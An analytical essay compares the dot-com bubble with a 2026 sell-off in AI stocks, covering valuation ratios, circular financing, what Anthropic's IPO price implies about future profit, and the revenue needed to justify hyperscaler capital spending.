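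In March 2000 the network-equipment company 3Com sold a few percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made pocket computers. It promised to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, with 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. But at the end of Palm's first day of trading, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. The Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth about $143, so investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com at minus $61 a share. DeLong and Magin report that the anomaly lasted more than two months and that there were five similar cases in the late 1990s.

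Palm is better evidence of mispricing than any price-earnings ratio, because nobody needs to forecast the internet's future to see the mistake. But it is evidence about only a handful of companies with very few shares on the market, and nobody can do the same calculation for Microsoft or the Nasdaq as a whole.

Big first-day gains encouraged more founders to start companies and more banks to take them public, since the banks earned fees on each sale. Some companies went public with no profit and hardly any revenue. Older businesses added ".com" to their names, which cost little but didn't bring in customers by itself. Some people left their jobs to trade shares. In 1999, shares of the wireless company Qualcomm rose by 2,619% and the Nasdaq rose by 86%. The S&P 500 gained 20%, but more shares fell that year than rose, as investors sold slower-growing companies to buy internet ones.

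The Nasdaq's rise also accelerated. The index took 758 trading days to go from 1,000 to 2,000 and another 329 to reach 3,000. It then took only 38 to pass 4,000, at the end of December 1999, and 49 more to pass 5,000. DeLong and Magin find no news about the companies' prospects that would explain such a rise.

### Fibre, traffic forecasts and supplier loans

Internet companies needed networks, and the telecom companies that built them spent far more than the dot-coms did. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American market to new competitors. Over the next five years the industry invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks.

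The builders relied on forecasts of internet traffic that were badly wrong. People in the industry, especially at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would grow almost thirteenfold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that, after a burst in the mid-1990s, traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. A network built to handle 2,000-fold growth would therefore be almost empty, even though demand had grown extremely fast.

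Several rivals made the same plans at once, each hoping to carry much of the same traffic. They also had reason to lay more cable than even they expected to need, because most of the cost of a fibre route is in planning, permits and digging, and adding fibres to an open trench costs little. Better equipment at the ends also allowed each fibre to carry more data. Much of the cable remained unused, or "dark".

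Equipment makers lent some customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend as much as $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided broadband to businesses. Winstar's revenue in 1999 was $446 million.

Suppose a supplier lends a network builder $100 million, and the builder uses it to buy equipment that cost the supplier $60 million to make. The supplier reports $100 million in sales and a $40 million profit, although no money has come in from outside. Investors see rapid growth, which pushes up the supplier's share price. If the builder later fails and the equipment has little resale value, the supplier has to write off the loan. The reported profit disappears, and the supplier loses a customer and the $60 million it spent making the equipment. Such loans are a form of circular financing, and they can make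 demand look strong even when customers have no other way to pay.

Some network operators also reported growth by selling each other the right to use their cables, often for similar amounts, and recording the sales as revenue. These "hollow swaps" gave neither side a new paying user. KPNQwest, a Dutch-American company building a 13,000-kilometre network across Europe, made such swaps and went bankrupt in 2002.

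### How it ended

The Nasdaq peaked at a close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. Several things went wrong for internet companies around that time, but nobody has shown that any one of them was decisive.

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points between mid-1999 and May 2000. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and the profits investors expected from internet companies were far in the future. Higher rates also made safe bonds more attractive. But Greenspan later observed that the increases had hardly held back share prices at the time, so they explain at most part of the crash.

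The supply of shares was also growing, because lock-ups on the many companies that had gone public in late 1999 expired in the spring and summer of 2000. In the invented example above, the end of the lock-up raises the number of shares that can be traded from 5 million to 50 million. Insiders with large paper fortunes had good reason to sell some of their shares. The investor John Templeton had anticipated this selling and shorted many technology stocks just before their lock-ups ended.

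Companies were also running out of money. On 20 March the financial weekly Barron's published a list of internet companies that would soon have no cash left. A company with $30 million in the bank that loses $5 million a month has six months to find new investors, who will invest only if they believe in its future. The same day MicroStrategy, a software company, admitted that it had overstated its revenue, and its shares lost 62%. In the week ending 14 April, the Nasdaq fell by 25%.

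Falling share prices then removed the companies' main source of funds. Dot-coms that could no longer sell shares cut their advertising, many of which had been placed on other dot-coms' websites, and bought fewer servers and less network capacity. The online pet shop Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after its shares first traded. By then most internet shares had lost about three-quarters of their value.

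The telecom companies lasted longer because they had borrowed more, but they owed interest whether or not anyone used their cables. Lucent stopped lending to Winstar in 2001, and Winstar went bankrupt that April. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, followed in January 2002. In July 2002, WorldCom, which had hidden billions of dollars in costs, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. People who had bought failed telecom companies' bonds recovered little more than 20% of their money.

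Investment in technology collapsed along with the shares. In *Economic volatility* (2002), a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, Greenspan explained that demand for many high-tech products had been doubling or tripling every year, but supply had often grown even faster. High-tech manufacturers expanded their capacity by more than 40% in 2000. Their shareholders did not get a good return, despite the rapid growth in demand.

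The American economy was in recession from March to November 2001. The attacks of 11 September made it worse, but the recession was mild, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly. Share prices continued to fall for almost a year after the recession ended. By 9 October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78% from its peak, and American shares as a whole had lost about $5 trillion. In 1996 Greenspan had raised the dangers of a prolonged fall in asset prices and of damage to the wider economy. The fall in share prices was certainly prolonged, but it did much less damage to the wider economy than Japan had suffered.

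After a fall of 78%, a price has to rise about 4.5-fold to recover. The Nasdaq closed above its old peak on 23 April 2015, at 5,056.06 according to the official series, FRED's *NASDAQ Composite Index*. Adjusted for inflation, it was still approaching that peak in 2017. Even the inflation-adjusted figure overstates how well investors recovered, because the exchange removes failed companies from the index and adds new ones, and shareholders in a failed company such as Pets.com gained nothing from the later success of a new one such as Google.

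### Who lost and what survived

When investors bought mattered more than whether they chose technology or other industries. DeLong and Magin looked at the ten most valuable American technology companies of January 1998, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Dell. By late 2005, six of them had earned their shareholders more than 10% a year after inflation, and only two had lost money. People who bought near the peak two years later did far worse, even with sound companies. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, survived comfortably, but its shares fell by about 80%.

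Lenders and employees lost as well. Staff who had accepted share options in place of pay found them worthless, often before they were allowed to sell, and programmers lost their jobs in large numbers. Some insiders did well by selling shares before the crash. Gary Winnick, founder of Global Crossing, sold $748 million worth, and Philip Anschutz of the telecom company Qwest sold $1.9 billion worth.

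Bankruptcy gave the networks new owners but left the cables in place. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002, emerged the next year as AboveNet with much less debt, and sold itself to a competitor for $2.2 billion in 2012. New owners who had paid little for a network could charge low prices and still make a profit. The cheap capacity helped later internet companies offer video and other data-heavy services. Krugman recalls a Qwest advertisement from the boom in which a traveller at a depressing motel learns that every room offers every film ever made. Streaming services later came close to offering that, but the investors who paid for the original cables received little of the income.

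Amazon and eBay survived, and about half of all dot-com companies were still in business in 2004, though at much lower valuations. Many of the gains went to companies outside the technology industry. DeLong and Magin give the example of the retailer Walmart, which used the new technology to cut its costs, benefiting its shareholders and customers. Investors in 1999 correctly expected the internet to change the economy, but they misjudged which companies would profit and overpaid even for some that did.

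Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist who lost 90% of his wealth in the crash, still thinks the mania was useful because investors would never have paid for the internet's main cables and software without it. That may be true of some of the spending, but it doesn't mean the country needed so much cable so soon. A slower build-out would have provided much of the same network with fewer bankruptcies, though perhaps some years later.

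### Could anyone have known?

At Jackson Hole in 2002, Greenspan explained why the Federal Reserve had not stopped the bubble. He said that despite the Fed's suspicions, it was "very difficult to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact", when its bursting confirmed that it had existed.

He illustrated the difficulty with the formula for fundamental value. The S&P 500's price-earnings ratio had roughly doubled in the five years to 2000, from 15 to almost 30. If companies pay out 60% of their profits, shareholders receive 4% of the price each year at a ratio of 15 (0.6/15) and 2% at a ratio of 30. In the formula, that percentage is the required return minus the growth rate. The higher price therefore made sense only if investors expected profits to grow 2 percentage points faster for ever, accepted a return 2 points lower, or did some of both, and it is impossible to tell which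 from prices alone.

Greenspan considered such a lasting rise in growth extraordinary. After fifty years, it would make profits about 2.7 times what they would otherwise have been. A lower required return was easier to defend, since recessions had become rarer and shares might have become safer. He concluded from the later fall in prices that they had been too high. This is weak reasoning, because prices can also fall because of bad news or because investors have good reason to become more nervous.

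His critics reply that the warning signs were visible before the crash. Campbell and Shiller had been warning about high stock prices since 1996, and by January 2000 their preferred measure, CAPE, stood at 44.9, far above the previous record of 28.0, set in 1929. In July 1999 Greenspan told Congress that euphoria could drive shares to "unsupportable" levels. That December, Carlson (1999), an economist at one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, asked in *The Recent Ascent in Stock Prices* whether investors had become irrationally exuberant.

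Records of the Federal Reserve's private discussions make his defence harder to accept. Some members of its interest-rate committee argued in the autumn of 1996, and again in the spring of 1998, for raising rates to burst the bubble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Chief Now Blamed for Inflating Stock Bubble*. Gongloff (2002) reported evidence that Greenspan had recognised the bubble in the late 1990s and considered acting against it. He had claimed some success against stock speculation in February 1994, when he told colleagues that they "partially broke the back of an emerging speculation in equities" (quoted by DeLong and Magin).

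Greenspan also argued that, whether or not he recognised the bubble, a small increase in interest rates would not have stopped it. The Federal Reserve had raised rates by about 3 percentage points in the year to February 1989 and again from February 1994, and both times share prices rose strongly once it had finished. An increase large enough to end the boom would probably have caused a recession, which he wanted to avoid, so he preferred to wait and limit the damage afterwards.

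Like Fama, he thought that investors would act on any reliable warning sign before a bubble could form. But the Palm pricing error lasted more than two months, even though anyone with a newspaper and a calculator could find it.

The two sides are partly talking about different degrees of certainty. High valuations gave good grounds for expecting poor returns over ten years, and Campbell and Shiller said so in time for investors to hold fewer shares. But they also admitted that they did not believe the catastrophic fall their equation predicted, because the ratio in January 2000 was so far outside past experience. A saver can act on a forecast like this at modest cost, but a central bank that raises interest rates far enough to end a boom may put many people out of work. Had it done so in December 1996, it would have acted about two years before most of the bubble had formed.

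## Share prices against profits, in 2000 and in 2026

CAPE reached a record of almost 45 at the height of the dot-com boom and came close to that level again in 2026. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger 2026) puts it at 40.3 on 9 September, a few weeks before AI shares began to fall. Relative to forecast profits, however, technology shares looked cheaper than the S&P 500 as a whole by early November.

| Measure | Dot-com boom | AI boom, before the fall | During the fall |
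|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, S&P 500 | 44.2 (late 1999) | 40.3 (9 September 2026) | – |
| Price to forecast profit, technology sector | about 48 (March 2000) | about 30 (November 2025) | 17.1 (5 November 2026) |
| Price to forecast profit, S&P 500 | about 25 (March 2000) | about 22 (November 2025) | 17.9 (5 November 2026) |
| Technology's share of forecast profits, divided by its share of market value | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
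| Newly listed companies making losses | about 80% (2000) | – | no full-year count yet (2026) |

The ratios for 5 November come from Reuters, as reported in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). Technology had not been cheaper than the index on this measure since 2017. The fall continued, and on 4 December bangkokbiznews' *เจาะวัฏจักรหุ้นเทคฯ สหรัฐฯ* (2026) cited analysts who said the valuation of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, was at its lowest in nearly ten years.

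The fourth row follows from the two above it. In March 2000 technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value but only about a sixth of its expected profits, so a dollar invested in technology shares bought about half as much expected profit as a dollar invested in the whole index. In November 2026 their share of expected profits was slightly larger than their share of the value. The comparison leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest spenders on AI but which the index assigns to other sectors.

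The figure for newly listed companies comes from the economist Jay Ritter, who has counted American listings for decades. The figure is a weak warning sign, because about 80% of the companies that listed in 2018 were also losing money, and share prices rose strongly the next year. It can also depend on which measure of profit is used. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion, and $94 billion of the total was an accounting charge, mostly for a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for its shares.

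### Why the two ratios disagree

CAPE uses the past ten years of profits, while the forecast ratio uses the profit expected over the next twelve months. A CAPE of about 40 and a forecast ratio of about 18 are consistent if expected profit is roughly double the ten-year average. In 2000 it was about 1.8 times the average, so forecast profits are further above the average in 2026 than they were at the dot-com peak. American shares are moderately priced if profits stay that high, but nearly as expensive as in 1999 if profits return to the average.

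Leger's CAPE-based model gives an expected return on the S&P 500 of only 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, before inflation. Ten-year US government bonds yielded nearly 5% in November. But Leger stresses that valuations predict returns poorly over one to five years, as Campbell and Shiller had found for a single year. A 10% fall in prices would still leave CAPE at about 36, so that alone would not change the long-run forecast much.

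Much of the drop in the forecast ratio came from rising forecasts, and the drop began before prices fell. On 21 September, Yardeni (2026) observed in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* that analysts were raising their profit forecasts faster than share prices were rising. Keith Lerner and Jake Reid, of the investment firm Truist, calculated that analysts had raised forecasts for technology companies by about 17% in the three months to the end of October. With prices unchanged, that alone would lower the ratio by about 15%. According to 樊 (2026), in *堪比互联网泡沫破灭和金融危机！美国科技股市盈率暴跌42%，转折点是否临近*, they also found that the sector's ratio fell by about 42% over twelve months. It was then below its level at the start of the bull market in late 2022. By the peak in 2000, in contrast, the ratio had more than doubled.

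### Cisco and Nvidia

Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It sold the equipment that every internet company needed, much as Nvidia sells processors to almost everyone in AI.

| | Cisco | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to July 2000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Revenue | $18.9 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 55% | 103% |
| Net profit | $2.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
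| Profit per $100 of revenue | $14 | $56 |
| Market value divided by yearly profit | about 200, at the March 2000 peak | 18, at the market value of October 2025 |

The Nvidia results come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The last line compares four times the quarter's profit, or $261 billion, with the company's value a year earlier, $4.7 trillion. To trade at Cisco's ratio, Nvidia would have to be worth about $52 trillion.

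Cisco's shares did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025, although its yearly profit had nearly quadrupled by then. Shareholders who bought at the peak paid 200 times the company's yearly profit, which only much greater growth could have justified. Nvidia's shareholders have not overpaid on anything like the same scale.

In late 2000 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, expected growth of 30% to 50% a year. Then customers who had bought equipment with borrowed money or the proceeds of share sales stopped ordering. Cisco's revenue fell by 30% in a single quarter in early 2001, and the company wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. Nvidia now forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Cisco's experience suggests that suppliers, who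 know their order books better than anyone, don't know much about how long their customers can keep paying.

### When the profits themselves are inflated

A low price-earnings ratio is not reassuring if profits depend on a spending boom. Data centre products bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and a large part of the rise in technology profits comes from companies that sell to data centre builders.

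Accounting rules make the effect stronger. Suppose Harrow Compute, the fictional neocloud, buys $100 million of servers from a supplier with Nvidia's profit margin. The supplier reports $56 million of profit immediately. Harrow spreads the cost over five years, so it deducts only $20 million in the first year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $36 million that year, even if no customer has paid for an AI service yet.

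If Harrow buys another $100 million of servers every year, the supplier keeps earning $56 million a year, but Harrow's annual depreciation rises by $20 million each year until it reaches $100 million. By the fifth year, the purchases reduce the two companies' combined annual profit by $44 million, even though orders have never fallen. Only money from Harrow's customers can make up the difference. A stock market that contains both buyers and suppliers therefore looks most profitable while spending is accelerating, and its profits can start to fall as soon as spending levels off.

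The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. It also acknowledges, as Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, that the hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. This counts in favour of the boom, though those earnings do not yet include most of the depreciation on recent purchases.

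Profit forecasts would have to be badly wrong for technology shares to be as expensive as they were in 2000. If profits came in at half the forecast, the sector's price-to-earnings ratio would be 34 instead of 17. For the ratio to reach 48, as it did in 2000, profits would have to be 64% below the forecast. Investors also seem to expect some disappointment already. Chip makers and mining companies often have their lowest ratios when profits peak, because buyers don't believe the profits will last. Lerner and Reid, who advised clients to consider buying again, argue that prices allow for cuts to the forecasts and could rebound sharply if the cuts don't come.

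### What Anthropic's price requires

Anthropic has too little profit for a price-earnings ratio to mean much, but one can ask what profit would justify its price. The company sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

For a buyer to earn 10% a year for ten years, that $1.5 trillion has to grow to $3.9 trillion (1.5 × 1.1¹⁰). If the shares then trade at 25 times profit, Anthropic must earn $156 billion a year. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $519 billion. The table shows how the answer changes with each assumption.

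| Yearly return | Final price-earnings ratio | Profit margin | Profit needed in 2036 | Revenue needed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 30% | $156 billion | $519 billion |
| 12% | 25 | 30% | $186 billion | $621 billion |
| 10% | 15 | 30% | $259 billion | $865 billion |
| 10% | 25 | 15% | $156 billion | $1,037 billion |

A profit of $156 billion is large, but Nvidia was earning at a yearly rate of $261 billion in the autumn of 2026. The profit needed to justify a share price is proportional to that price, so when the shares dropped soon after the listing, the required profit dropped by the same percentage.

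Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, and it would have to grow by 31% a year for ten years to reach $519 billion. The required growth falls to 23% a year if the starting point is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, or $68 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* that annualized revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October, which lowers the required growth to 21%.

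Amazon achieved this kind of growth when its revenue rose from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or about 24% a year. But it made a loss in 2022, and in its better years it kept only a few cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. The 30% margin is therefore a bolder assumption than the revenue.

So far Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence on margins. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Excluding payments in shares and certain charitable donations, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. The company blames the decline on computing power it had to rent at short notice, and expects long-term contracts to be cheaper. But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was less than its spending on computing in late 2025, and had risen to $2.08 for each dollar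 of that spending by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the figure fell to $1.72.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, separately calculated what would justify the $965 billion valuation that private investors had agreed in May. It found that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with a gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. At a gross margin below 35%, Anthropic would be worth 70% to 81% less. PitchBook's requirement is much harder to meet than the one in the ten-year calculation, because it allows only four years for the growth.

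The ten-year calculation leaves out new shares, dividends and cash reserves. If Anthropic issues new shares to pay staff or raise money, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the profit. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the profit needed would rise from $156 billion to $190 billion. Dividends paid during the ten years and the company's large cash reserves would lower the profit needed.

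The sum also leaves out what happens if growth stops early. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and about $448 billion of that falls due before 2031. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts listed in the original filing were non-cancellable. Customers, by contrast, had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to record. Most customers pay for what they use and can stop, so Anthropic's costs are far more certain than its income, though the low contract figure does not mean that demand is about to disappear.

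The 10% return assumes that Anthropic succeeds. If there were an equal chance that its shares became worthless, success would have to be worth twice as much for buyers to earn 10% on average. That would take a profit of $311 billion and revenue of more than $1 trillion.

The price reflects the opinion of a rather small group of buyers. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the offering was for 825 million shares, at an estimated $70 to $78 each. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered less than 5% of the company. Many dot-com listings offered a similarly small fraction. However, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its valuation. In September 2025 private investors valued the company at about 33 times its annualized revenue (quarterly revenue multiplied by four), and in November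 2026 the ratio was about 22.

### The case that such prices are rational

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. This follows from the formula for fundamental value, P = D/(r − g), even though investors usually dislike uncertainty.

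In the Harrow example, the payout is $1.50 a share next year and investors require an 8% return. If they know the payout will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $50. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the average is still 5%, but the share's expected value rises to $90, because it is worth $30 at 3% growth and $150 at 7%. The higher growth rate adds $100 to the $50 value, while the lower one takes away only $20.

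Over time, investors learn what the growth rate is. If it turns out to be 3%, the price falls from $90 to $30. A chart of the share price would look like a bursting bubble, even though $90 was a reasonable price when nobody knew the growth rate.

The result depends on a wide range of possible growth rates. If the two cases are 4% and 6%, the expected value is only $56. Assuming enough uncertainty could justify almost any price, so Pástor and Veronesi checked their explanation against the volatility of share prices. More uncertainty should make prices more volatile, because each piece of news changes investors' estimates. They found that the uncertainty needed to explain the Nasdaq's level in March 2000 was high but plausible, and that it could also explain the shares' volatility. Uncertainty can't explain the Palm case, where investors put a negative value on the rest of 3Com.

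In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi added a reason why prices might fall even if the technology succeeds. While a new industry is small, its failure would hardly hurt an investor who owns many other shares, so investors accept a modest return. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, they can no longer spread the risk. They demand a higher return, which raises r in the formula and lowers the price. This could plausibly be happening now that AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railways before the Civil War and in the internet boom.

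Furman makes a more extreme version of the argument, which he calls "small probabilities of infinity", in his conversation with Krugman. He argues that even a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" could justify its price. If Anthropic has a 4% chance of being worth $100 trillion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value in 2036 is $4 trillion, slightly more than the $3.9 trillion a buyer needs for a 10% return.

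At 25 times profit, a $100 trillion valuation requires earning $4 trillion a year, roughly as much as all American companies together earn today. Some companies encourage investors to think on this scale. SpaceX, which went public as an AI company in 2026, predicted that it could eventually make $26.5 trillion in AI sales, according to Landymore. Anthropic's hopes rest on AI that improves itself, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the core of its business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build it.

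Furman's argument is valid as arithmetic, but it is hard to use. Someone who puts the chance of a payoff at 2% instead of 4% will think the shares are worth half as much, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two figures. A total loss would not settle the question either, because even if the chance is 4%, a buyer who pays the fair price still loses everything 96 times out of 100.

It also assumes that shareholders would receive the profits. Governments would press a company that earned as much as all American business hard to share the money or give up some of its power, so shareholders might have the least control in the scenario that justifies the price. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of everyone its conduct affects. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

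### Why customers may keep most of the gains

The counterargument is that AI can succeed without making its developers very profitable. Furman's reasons are that customers can easily switch providers and that older models are good enough for most work. Both have some support in how businesses behave. Sacra reports that many companies use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

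Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of the quarter's revenue, and greater use more than made up for it. But customers can also save a great deal by switching from Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5.1 model to Sonnet 5.5, which costs a fifth as much per unit of text. If Furman is right about what most people need, many will eventually do so.

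Anthropic also depends on its competitors for sales. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue.

So far, however, customers have stayed and bought far more. Those who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to Sacra's account of the filing. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year. Customers clearly value the product, but these figures come from a year when businesses were using AI for more and more tasks. They are little help in predicting what customers would do if their budgets stopped growing and a rival offered the same quality for half the price.

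Investors have another historical reason for caution besides the dot-com boom. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers received nearly all the rest. If AI developers kept the same share, a yearly profit of $156 billion for Anthropic alone would correspond to about $7 trillion a year in total benefits to society.

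Nordhaus's figure is an average, and a few companies have done far better. Microsoft and Google earned high profits from new technologies for decades, Microsoft because other software ran only on Windows and Google because it won most of the search market. Anthropic would need a similar hold over its customers to keep a 30% margin on half a trillion dollars of revenue.

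## Spending on AI against the revenue it brings in

Anthropic's shareholders can wait ten years for large profits, but the companies that build data centres for it need their money back sooner because much of the equipment becomes outdated within a few years. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of about $740 billion for 2026, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans up to $88 billion more. In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

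| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Latest revenue from cloud computing or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39% on a year earlier |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | Google Cloud's sales up 103% on a year earlier |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Azure, its cloud unit, at a run rate of $133 billion a year |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | – |
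| OpenAI | – | $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly triple a year earlier |
| Anthropic | – | $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times a year earlier |

The cloud figures come from Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026) and ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from 杨's *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (2026).

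Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about eightfold in six years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in each of the next four years.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is far more than a year earlier. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites rough estimates of $40 billion to $60 billion for the whole industry's direct AI revenue in 2025. But $108 billion is only about a seventh of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Revenue and investment don't have to match in any single year, however, because a data centre bought in 2026 can earn money for years.

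Cloud revenue is much larger, but most of these companies' cloud customers were paying for storage, databases and websites long before the AI boom. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of that was for AI. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that, according to the cloud companies, customers who run AI also buy more of the ordinary services, so some of that ordinary revenue may depend on AI too.

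### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a tool that reviews contracts. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $50 to use its model, Anthropic pays Amazon $30 for computing power, and Amazon spends $20 of that on new Nvidia chips. Together, the four companies report $200 in sales, but only $100 came from outside the industry.

Nvidia's revenue is a particularly poor measure of what AI earns, because most of it is money that hyperscalers record as capital spending. Counting it as AI revenue means comparing that spending with itself.

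Cloud totals can have a similar problem. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the research firm Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services. Anthropic rents computing power from other companies on the list, so a total that includes both its sales and theirs may count its rent twice. Catalyst avoids this by counting only what consumers and businesses pay for AI applications and leaving out the fees that application makers pass on to model developers.

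### What one year's spending has to earn

A simple calculation gives the revenue that $740 billion of spending would need, assuming that 60% goes on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty, that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that running costs such as power and wages take 30% of revenue.

| Yearly amount | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
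| Depreciation of chips costing $444 billion | $89 billion | $148 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings costing $296 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 10% return on $740 billion | $74 billion | $74 billion |
| Total to cover | $178 billion | $237 billion |
| Revenue needed (total divided by 0.7) | $254 billion | $338 billion |

The calculation slightly overstates the revenue needed, because it assumes a 10% return on the full $740 billion every year, although depreciation gradually returns part of that money to investors. With level payments, as on a mortgage, the owners would need $217 billion in revenue a year, or $305 billion if the chips last three years. If running costs took half of revenue instead of 30%, the original $254 billion would rise to $355 billion.

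Not all of the spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all the cloud companies need machines for their older services. If a quarter of the total is not for AI, the AI part needs $190 billion instead of $254 billion. Some of the money also covers higher prices rather than extra capacity. More expensive parts, including memory, added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

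The $254 billion is revenue for the owners of the data centres, and final customers would have to pay more than that. If developers rented all the new capacity and took in $1.72 for each dollar of computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their customers would have to pay them roughly $440 billion a year. But Meta and Google use much of their computing power themselves. If AI makes their advertising more effective, the gain appears in their accounts as advertising revenue rather than AI revenue.

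On these assumptions, every dollar spent requires about 34 cents of revenue a year, so the revenue needed grows with each year of spending. If the $154 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2023 is taken as their ordinary annual spending, they spent about $970 billion above that level in total from 2024 to 2026, which requires about $330 billion of revenue a year. If analysts' forecasts of spending up to 2030 are right, the revenue needed will be about $1.6 trillion a year by the early 2030s.

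### How earlier estimates have fared

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known early estimate of the revenue needed to justify spending on AI in September 2023. Nvidia was then selling chips at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled this to allow for the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies using the chips would want a gross margin of 50%, which gave $200 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with $150 billion of chips and got $600 billion.

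Each of Cahn's figures is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole life. Writers often quote the figures as yearly targets, as *AI Capex Arms Race* does with the $600 billion. That reading holds if companies keep buying chips at the same pace, and they have bought far more. The same method gives about $1.7 trillion when applied to Nvidia's data centre sales in the autumn of 2026.

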